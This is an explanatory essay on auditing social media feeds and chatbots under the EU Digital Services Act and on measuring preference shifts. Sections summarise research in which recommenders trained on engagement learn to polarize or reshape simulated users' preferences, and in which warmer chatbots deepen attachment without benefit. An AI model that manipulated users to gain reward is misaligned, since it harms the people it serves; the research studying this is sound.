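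## The case for auditing systems in use

The main argument for auditing feeds and chatbots while people are using them is that some effects appear only after release. A feed that rewards insults, for example, will lead a politician to post more of them only if it reaches much of his audience, and no trial with a few thousand volunteers can reproduce that. Companies also change their ranking so often that the version an agency approved might soon be out of date.

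An agency would also need a pass mark. Tutt had one for self-driving cars, but feeds have no agreed measure like deaths per mile. The newest-first feed that Guess and colleagues tested was more civil than Facebook's usual one but showed more content from untrustworthy sources. To approve one over the other, an agency would have to decide how much incivility to accept in exchange for less content from untrustworthy sources. An auditor could measure both and hold the company accountable for the results.

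### Why approval may not fit AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, make the institutional argument. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA's power. The paper covers "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, not feeds. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as government licensing that depends on a required minimum of experiments, and they find that AI fits this model poorly in several ways.

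One difficulty is defining the product, because developers can retrain an AI model, give it new instructions or build it into other software. A feed is at least as hard to define, since the same code shows different people different things. An agency could license the code, the trained model or the stream of posts that each user gets, and each choice would require a different trial.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about harm. Regulators can design a trial for liver damage because they know that drugs sometimes cause it, but they can't design one to rule out an AI system's harms if nobody can list those harms, let alone put odds on them. The harms may also spread to people who never used the product, and several firms may share responsibility for it, with one training the model, another adapting it and a third selling it. The problem of shared responsibility hardly applies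 to the big feeds, because Meta and TikTok build and run their own.

Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of the problems with approval. On that view, governments should start with audits and might introduce licensing later.

Supporters of approval have reasonable replies. A licence could be limited, like Tutt's highway-only approval, for instance to a single feature for a year. There may be no agreed measure because none has been required, since drug companies too did much of their research only once the FDA demanded it. Harms that spread arguably strengthen the case for approval, because bystanders cannot protect themselves by avoiding the product. And if a regulator has to prove harm after release, people go on using the system while the regulator gathers proof. One law already works this way, and its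 record can be used to check how long gathering proof takes and how good the proof is.

### Four duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, order changes, or settle a case by accepting binding commitments. The core of the system is four articles:

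| Duty | Who acts | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company | Every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Its own data and analysis; it must keep the supporting documents for at least three years |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | The company | Once it has identified a risk | Its own account of whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" |
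| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm, at the company's expense | At least once a year | The company's data, documents and premises, and answers from its staff |
| Researcher access (Article 40) | The company supplies data; a national regulator vets researchers who want internal data | On an approved request, or without undue delay for public data | Internal records for vetted researchers; posts and other public material for a wider group |

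The "systemic" risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children and mental well-being. A company has to consider how its recommender system contributes to them. It later publishes its risk assessment together with the audit.

In the annual audit, auditors, most of them from accountancy and consulting firms, go through the Act duty by duty and judge whether the company complied. Each verdict is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The audit reports, which companies began publishing in late 2024, help establish whether a company has a complaints system or has done the required assessment. But the audit is not a test of the feed, because an auditor can reach a verdict on every duty without comparing the feed's users with people who had a different feed. The requirement that safeguards be effective does call for evidence about results, and for that evidence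 the auditor depends largely on what the company chose to measure.

Article 40 could supply better evidence because it lets outsiders ask questions that the company did not. Platforms have resisted even its easier half, which covers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for failing to give researchers this access. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) attributes the fine to transparency failures. In October 2025 the Commission had reached similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. These are formal accusations that the companies may still rebut. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's enforcement list showed no final decision on data access for either company.

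### TikTok Lite

The duty to assess a feature before launching it is the closest the Act comes to a trial before release. But the company is the first to judge whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact, and once it has done the assessment, it can launch without the Commission's approval.

In spring 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the European Commission demanded TikTok's risk assessment for the app within 24 hours, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU. It suspected that TikTok had launched them without first assessing whether they were addictive,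 especially for children, who might get past the age checks. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. On 5 August the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw them from the EU and not to bring them back in another form.

The case took 105 days from opening to settlement, which is very fast for a regulator, largely because the Commission could act on a missing document. It didn't have to show that the points made anyone watch compulsively, and nobody published a measurement of whether they did. Since the case ended in a settlement, it produced no ruling on which features count as critical. A reward scheme that pays people to watch videos is easy to classify as critical, but a company could plausibly call a change to one weight in a ranking formula routine, even though it might affect far more people.

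### When an assessment is not good enough

The TikTok Lite case left open how good an assessment has to be. The European Commission partly answered this in May 2026, when it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and had not properly assessed how its recommender system could spread illegal products. To check Temu's claims, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy goods from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

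This measured an actual outcome, and the result contradicted the company's assessment. It was possible because laboratories can test products such as chargers against safety standards. There is no agreed standard for how many sad videos make a feed unsafe for a fifteen-year-old. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another shopping site, €550 million, but it had not yet fined any company over a social media feed's effects on its users' minds.

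### Addictive design

The Commission has come closest to doing so in its cases against TikTok and Meta. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. It accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also thought the app's screen-time tools were weak because users could easily dismiss them. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

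In July the Commission made almost the same case against Instagram and Facebook. In both cases, its evidence consisted of the company's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction (for Meta, see the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

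Night-time use is a sensible measure, and leaving it out of an assessment is hard to defend. But it can't by itself show that infinite scroll is the cause, because a teenager who sleeps badly for other reasons may also be on TikTok at two in the morning. To test this, TikTok could switch off infinite scroll for a random group of users and compare their night-time use with everyone else's. The Commission can argue that a company failed to assess a risk without such an experiment, but it would need one to know how much its proposed remedy would help. The legal basis is also open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls it "contestable" in Meta's case and suggests that the announcement is better seen as strategic and symbolic.

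### Rabbit holes on TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to TikTok's recommender system itself, alleging that the more someone interacts with videos about, say, sadness or body image, the more of them the "For You" feed shows. Officials told reporters they knew of no regulator that had taken such action before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The officials had deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such clip is harmless to most people, but the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them.

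In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok had already accepted that repeated videos on one theme, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can affect well-being even when each video is acceptable. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the company put Concentrated Content into a broad category with other risks, such as excessive use and dangerous challenges, and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

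The main safeguard is dispersion, software meant to avoid showing a run of similar videos. TikTok did not say how much repetition the software allows. In support of the lower rating, it cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so, as Isola points out, the removals can't be used to judge whether it works. If dispersion cut a typical run of videos about loneliness from forty to five, the number of removals would be the same as if it did nothing. Similarly, TikTok judged its user controls by how many people had adopted them, which doesn't show whether the controls helped those people.

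More relevantly, the Commission measured how well the controls worked in practice. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and also obtained internal documents and data. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. An official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Independent researchers have found a similar problem with the "not interested" option. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that it was the most effective way to get the feed to stop showing a topic, but that TikTok had made it hard to find. Once their accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

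That agreement is valuable because the Commission keeps its own testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok may inspect the evidence against it, but outside scientists cannot repeat the tests.

Both investigations measured what the feed showed and whether a user could change it. Neither estimated how much sadder, or more dissatisfied with their bodies, people became than they would have been with another feed. The Commission's claim about harm to mental health rests on expert judgement. That may well be enough to justify action to protect vulnerable teenagers, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown. The effects of the proposed remedies are also unknown. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users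 say they want, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok could run an experiment to find out whether people feel better with a feed that doesn't use viewing time.

TikTok may already hold some of the necessary data. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose those users at random, comparing them with the rest would show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. If it also had survey data on users' moods, or records of later use at night, for both groups, it could estimate some effects on people. Researchers could seek such data under Article 40, which covers research into whether safeguards work.

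The control group also shows why such experiments need outside oversight. It included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing averages could not establish whether the missing safeguard would have saved him. A company that expects a safeguard to protect teenagers needs a strong reason to withhold it from millions of people, and a rule for ending the experiment once the benefit is clear.

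### Does the record favour audits?

The European Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and published its findings on the recommender system, which are still preliminary, more than two and a half years later. TikTok's feed kept running during that time, as supporters of approval would have predicted. A case about scam advertisements also supports their view. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission alleges that the risk of such scams remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. If that is right, Meta recorded the risk each year without reducing it much.

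A trial before release would probably not have caught the problem with TikTok's feed. The harm that the Commission alleges builds up over many videos and falls mainly on vulnerable people, and the feed has been changing for years. The investigators made their findings by examining a mature system and the company's records of it. Much of the delay also comes from placing the burden of proof on the regulator, which a law could change without requiring approval before release. For example, the law could count a safeguard as effective only if the company had shown in an experiment that it worked.

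Some critics would prefer firm rules about design. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that regulators should stop tinkering and set clear rules for safer platforms. The Commission moved in that direction in September 2026 when it proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Such a rule is quicker to enforce than a duty to assess risk, because an inspector can check which signals the ranking uses. Someone would still need to measure whether children were better off.

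On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine under the Act. A company's duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it, so OpenAI's first risk assessment should be due around the end of the year. By early November the Commission had not published the decision, and it was unclear how much of ChatGPT's ordinary conversation the decision covers. The Act's list of systemic risks includes harm to mental well-being and to elections, but it does not mention changes in what people want or a weaker ability to reason without help, so OpenAI will have to decide whether and how to measure those.

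## Can a change in preferences be measured, and which changes are unwanted?

A company that wanted to know whether its feed changes what people want would probably start with its click records, but different causes can produce the same clicks. Suppose a woman watched mostly gardening videos in January and mostly boxing in June. She may have lost interest in gardening and acquired a taste for boxing, which would be a preference shift. She may have been a boxing fan all along without knowing it until the feed showed her a fight. Or the feed may have stopped offering gardening videos, so she picked the best of what was left.

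### Why click records are not enough

People with different interests can also leave identical records. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A recommender that has only the clicks will treat them the same way, although Alice is more likely to read an article about national politics next.

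Such records can change even when a person's preferences don't. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) used Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing by 99,355 users to compare the mix of product categories each person reviewed from one month to the next. On a scale where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap, the average difference was 0.795, which Bae treats as evidence that preferences drift almost everywhere. But someone who reviews a laptop in March and a winter coat in April would score 1 without any change of taste, because she doesn't need a second laptop.

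A changed menu is the easiest of these explanations to test. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. The researchers gave each group more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles. An experiment like this can show how far people's viewing depends on what is on display, but not whether their tastes have changed, because the groups are still seeing different titles when they choose. To test that, Netflix could afterwards offer every group the same titles and see whether their choices still differed. It would have to choose the titles by hand, since a recommender that had learned from the previous five weeks might go on offering more films to the people who had just been watching them.

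Even a lasting difference could mean that people had discovered what they already liked, not that their tastes had changed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to estimate them from experience. Suppose she thinks product A is worth 3 to her and product B is worth 1, but the true values are the reverse. If a company always sells her the two together, she gets 4, as she expected, and never discovers her mistake. If it sold her B alone, she would get 3 where she had expected 1, and would revise her estimate. In the model, she learns fastest when products are sold singly, and bundles built around what she already consumes most slow her learning.

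This is theory, without data on real consumers, but it implies that a test can't treat stable preferences as proof that a feed is harmless. Users may want the same things year after year because the feed keeps them from finding out what else they would enjoy.

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by letting people sample widely before an experiment starts. If the woman had already watched twenty boxing matches and disliked them all, it would be hard to call her later enthusiasm a discovery. Interventions during ordinary use may also help. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment with sleep reminders, suggests using interventions to identify preferences that users have not yet shown.

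### Why training can reward changing users

Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that the system can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. If moderates leave a site, its average user becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. A test of preference shift therefore has to follow the same people throughout, including those who leave.

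Whether a system will exploit this opportunity depends partly on the time horizon used in its training. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that each right-wing post she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

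Suppose that seven right-wing posts would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 70%. (The seven and the 70% are invented.) If the recommender showed her only left-wing posts, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it showed her the seven right-wing posts first, it would get 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 clicks from those and 23 × 0.7 = 16.1 from the rest, or 16.8 in total. Training a system on total clicks therefore rewards it for provoking her. A system trained only to win the next click would never show her the right-wing posts, because each has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing post.

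The simulated recommender, trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, learned to do much the same. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the other side, and the second half showing posts that the newly polarized user would click on. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users but mostly left the centrist alone, because the simulation gave it no way to polarize him. A simple alternative, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept showing the one that had received the most clicks, earned a similar reward. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system kept learning the manipulative policy. A company therefore can't assume that its recommender will manipulate people only when doing so earns much more reward.

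Krueger and colleagues found that short-sighted training can fail as a remedy. They gave learning systems a small game in which one move earned more reward in the current round and the other led to more reward in the next. Systems trained only on the current round should choose the first move, and ordinary ones almost always did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many copies of the system side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the systems then chose the second move, because copies that happened to choose it had scored better and multiplied. In a toy news recommender, the same outer layer made simulated users' interests drift further and faster.

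A company arguably does something similar when it runs A/B tests for months and keeps whichever version raised engagement most. Each version may have learned only to predict the next click, but the company selects for any effect on users over those months that raised engagement.

In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how exposure changed the simulated users. The simulations show that a learning system may find and exploit such a weakness if people have it, but they are not evidence that people do.

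### Estimating what users want

In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate these shifts before releasing a new recommender. They represent a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. With two features, cookery and crime, a user with u = (0.8, 0.6) likes both but prefers cookery. They calculate how much she values an item, which they call her engagement with it, by multiplying the matching numbers in u and x and adding the results. Her engagement with a pure cookery video, x = (1, 0), is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and her engagement with a pure crime video, x = (0, 1), is 0.6.

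The method then has four steps:

1. **Assume a choice model**, meaning a rule that links preferences to choices. The paper's rule makes the chance of choosing an item proportional to its share of the items on offer, multiplied by e^(β × engagement). The number β sets how consistently the user picks what she likes. With one cookery and one crime video on offer, the user above picks cookery about 55% of the time if β is 1, and about 69% of the time if β is 4.
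2. **Train a neural network on past interactions.** The network takes in what the old feed offered each user and what the user chose, then estimates the user's present preferences. The choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices that people really made.
3. **Simulate the new recommender.** It offers a list of items, the model picks one as the user might, and the program adds that choice to her history. The network then estimates her preferences again, and the cycle repeats.
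4. **Average over many simulated runs** to see where the new recommender would tend to take people.

Nearly everything depends on the first step, which assumes a link between people's preferences and their choices. Without that assumption, the researchers could not tell a change in what people want from a change in how they choose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even with it, several different estimates of someone's preferences may fit the same choices, so Bob's clicks would still look like an interest in politics.

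In the simulation, the researchers could compare the estimates with the users' true preferences, and the estimates were nearly as good as those of a benchmark given the exact way preferences changed. A company with real users could only check whether the network predicts users' choices. That check has some value, since a wrong choice model predicted choices less well in the simulation, but it would miss errors that don't affect the predictions.

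Old data creates another problem, because the previous recommender has already influenced the people in it. The paper describes a second network that uses each person's later choices to estimate what they wanted at the start. This could help with a weakness of the Meta experiments, in which many participants had already used Facebook for years. But the further back the estimate goes, the more it depends on the model being right.

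### Distance from a "safe" path

Once a company has an estimate of how preferences would change, it needs a way to decide which changes deserve attention. Carroll and colleagues compare the path that a recommender induces with a "safe" path that they are willing to trust. Their measure takes the items the user chose and asks how much less she would have valued them with the safe preferences:

D = sum over all steps of the expected value of (x · u induced − x · u safe)

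The dot stands for the multiplying and adding described above. "Expected" means an average over many simulated runs, since choices are partly random.

The paper uses two safe paths. One holds the user's initial preferences fixed, so any departure from them counts as suspicious. The other, the "natural" path, is how her preferences would have changed with the random feed that stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, the natural path would describe someone who could see everything on offer and develop her tastes freely, but nobody can observe such a person. A random feed removes the algorithm's influence but still reflects what the site supplies, so if half the site's videos are about crime, half of the feed will be too.

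In this calculation, an invented user starts out caring only about cookery, with u = (1, 0). The recommender shifts her interests towards crime over three steps. Random recommendations would have shifted them the same way, but more slowly.

| Step | Item chosen | Induced preferences | Natural preferences | Value under induced | Value under initial | Value under natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
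| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | | 2.56 | 1.40 | 2.20 |

The distance from her initial preferences is 2.56 − 1.40 = 1.16. The distance from the natural path is only 2.56 − 2.20 = 0.36, because she would have developed some interest in crime anyway. A reviewer who used the first baseline would blame the recommender for more than three times as much change as one who used the second.

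The measure can miss a large change in preferences. Suppose the user's tastes change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the feed only shows her programmes that mix cookery and crime equally, such as (0.7, 0.7). She values these at 0.7 before and after, so the distance is zero. D measures how much worse the chosen items look from the safe point of view, which does not always match how far the person's preferences have moved. A company that used it should also look at the estimated preferences themselves.

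### What the simulation found

To test the method, Carroll and colleagues created artificial users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users all started in roughly the same place and tended to adopt preferences that were convenient given what they expected the feed to offer. The researchers built in an incentive to manipulate them. In two regions of the circle, users chose more consistently, so a recommender that moved users there could get more engagement from them. The network learned from 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, with a quarter of them held back to check its predictions.

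The researchers then trained recommenders and scored each one over 1,000 simulated users. The combined score adds up the value of the chosen items under the preferences users had at the time, under their initial preferences and under their natural ones.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
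| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by gathering users in one part of the circle. The items those users chose had almost no value by their initial preferences. The distance from initial preferences, which is the first column of scores minus the second, was 7.57 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.72 for the short-sighted one.

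The penalized recommender got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon system, a moderate loss, and kept users much closer to both safe paths. Its high combined score was expected because the researchers had trained it on the same three measures, weighted equally. The result shows that the penalty works as designed, but not that the combined score captures what is good for users.

Those scores came from the simulated users' true preferences, which no company would have. When the researchers instead used the learned network to train and score recommenders, it still correctly ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized system's combined score at 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized system was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The largest error therefore favoured the recommender that changed users'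 preferences most. A company could more safely use such a method to compare two designs than to declare one of them harmless.

### Which changes are unwanted?

A large change from someone's initial preferences may be welcome, for example if she has learned to love opera or lost her taste for gambling. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count when an AI system has helped to change a person's preferences. They compare eight answers and find that each either permits influence that looks wrong or forbids too much.

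Their main example involves a man called Bob. An AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He would now rate being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he would rate being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system scores each round by the preferences Bob has at the time, much as a system trained on engagement does. Over three rounds, leaving him alone earns 30 points. Converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system scores higher by converting him, even though he starts out strongly opposed.

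Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, which makes them a tempting baseline. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when he first opened the app, the same standard would require the system to keep him one, and to win him back if he began to have doubts. Using this baseline can even justify actions that turn a person against his initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that followed his original ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there long after he had come to hate it.

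Natural preferences leave room for people to change their minds without the system's help. If Bob would have grown out of his beliefs anyway, the system should respect that. However, some products are meant to improve on what would have happened without them, such as a therapy app for someone whose habits would otherwise stay the same. Under this standard, harmful influence can also count as acceptable. Suppose a reader enjoys clickbait until it has disappointed her so often that she distrusts the whole site. If the site had never shown her any, she would still trust it and would rate every clickbait headline highly. A site that followed her natural preferences would therefore keep showing her clickbait forever.

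Being satisfied with a change in preferences afterwards doesn't show that the change was a good one. People may judge better after the event, since someone who has taken up running knows more about it than she did before, but the converted Bob is also delighted with his conversion. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat fast food every day. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. A survey at the end of a trial would record both her and Bob as satisfied.

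Most people probably use "unwanted change" to mean something closer to a change that the person would reject after careful thought, with the relevant facts and without pressure. The preferences she would hold under those conditions are called her reflectively endorsed preferences. No one can put a user into that ideal state, so somebody else has to guess what she would say. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she would be glad of it once she was up and energized. The tired Diana may still have good reasons to want an evening in peace, so the energized Diana is not necessarily the better judge, and a trainer that overrides the tired Diana is being paternalistic.

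Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. She rates the nudge at −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards, just as he rates the conspiracy theories. No formula that uses only these ratings can justify both the trainer nudging Diana and the feed leaving Bob alone. Reaching both conclusions requires other information, such as whether the system misled the person or whether the new beliefs are true. A fuller description of the two cases could include such facts, but someone would first have to decide which of them matter.

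The paper's most cautious standard permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In both Bob's case and Diana's, only doing nothing meets this standard. As a rule for feeds, it would forbid much that people value, but it could help sort test results. There is little reason to investigate a change that people welcome in advance and still like later, but if they would have refused it in advance and approve of it afterwards, a reviewer should find out how their minds were changed.

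Collecting both judgements would not cost much. Before a trial, researchers could ask people how they would feel about spending most of their evenings on the app in six months' time, or about losing interest in a hobby. They could ask again at the end, then explain what the feed had done and ask a third time. If approval fell sharply once people learned what had caused the change, that would be good evidence that they did not endorse it.

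### Tests on real people

Even in 2025 and 2026, very few experiments have tried to measure changes in what real people want from the systems they use. Simulations are much easier to run. *SimUSER* (2025) gave 50 artificial users, each played by an LLM, a feed of only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and most others lower. This matches a known effect in humans, but an LLM may have learned the pattern from descriptions of that effect in its training text. Experiments with political feeds come closer to real evidence. One on X shifted some users' opinions, though holding a view about policy is different from wanting more of the feed.

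The experiment that comes closest to measuring preference shift involved chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to want an AI companion more even as they enjoy it less. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to repeat it "wanting". The two usually go together, but in gambling and drug addiction, wanting can increase while liking declines.

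The researchers made an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. At the warm end, its replies included jokes, personal disclosures and expressions of care about the relationship, while at the cold end they were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the model at one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later, which helped separate the effects of repeated use from those of one conversation.

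After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Averaged over the month, people with the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. It rose over the four weeks in every group, and faster with warmer versions, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The warm versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

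This is better evidence of a preference shift than any click record, because the researchers asked people directly, more than once, and randomly assigned them to different versions. Some participants may have discovered that they had always wanted this kind of company, but if that were the whole explanation, their enjoyment should have held up better than it did. The effects on attachment were modest, and they come from what people said about themselves, not from what they later did. Calling the change unwanted would also require knowing how participants would have felt about it before they began.

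The study also shows how a short test can mislead a developer. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of single, brief exchanges, but the warm versions' advantage in engagement was nearly three times as large after one conversation as it was by the end of the month. The warm versions were never rated more helpful. Yet chatbots have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a clear upward trend in relationship-seeking behaviour. The typical 2025 model was already on the warm side of their scale, and moderate warmth, rather than the most extreme setting, produced the strongest attachment.

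## Does feed ranking change political attitudes?

Political opinions are easier to test than tastes, because researchers can ask everyone the same question about immigration or Ukraine, whatever their feeds have been showing them. The experiments with Meta detected no change in attitudes after three months of altered feeds. But many participants had used a ranked feed for years before the experiments took it away, so the results could not show what happens to people's attitudes when they start using one.

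### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested both on X in the summer of 2023. They didn't need X's cooperation because users could already choose between two tabs. "For you" ranked posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow, while "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each to one tab at random, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

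Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups:

| Answer in the final survey | Stayed on chronological (626 people) | Switched to algorithmic (580) | Stayed on algorithmic (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
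| Shared Republicans' policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one gave more conservative answers than those who stayed on the chronological feed, with differences of about 5 to 7 percentage points across the three political questions. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to any of the answers.

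Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.04 to 0.21. The estimate for switching the algorithm off was 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

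Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these are too rigid to change in seven weeks. That seems plausible, since someone can change their mind about a new criminal investigation without giving up a party they have supported for decades.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the result. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% versus 14.6%), while its share of liberal posts was only one point higher. It also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

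Suppose a woman switches to "For you" in July, sees a post by a conservative activist and follows him. When she goes back to "Following" in September, she still sees his posts because she follows him. Switching back turns off the algorithm's ranking, but she still follows the accounts she found through it.

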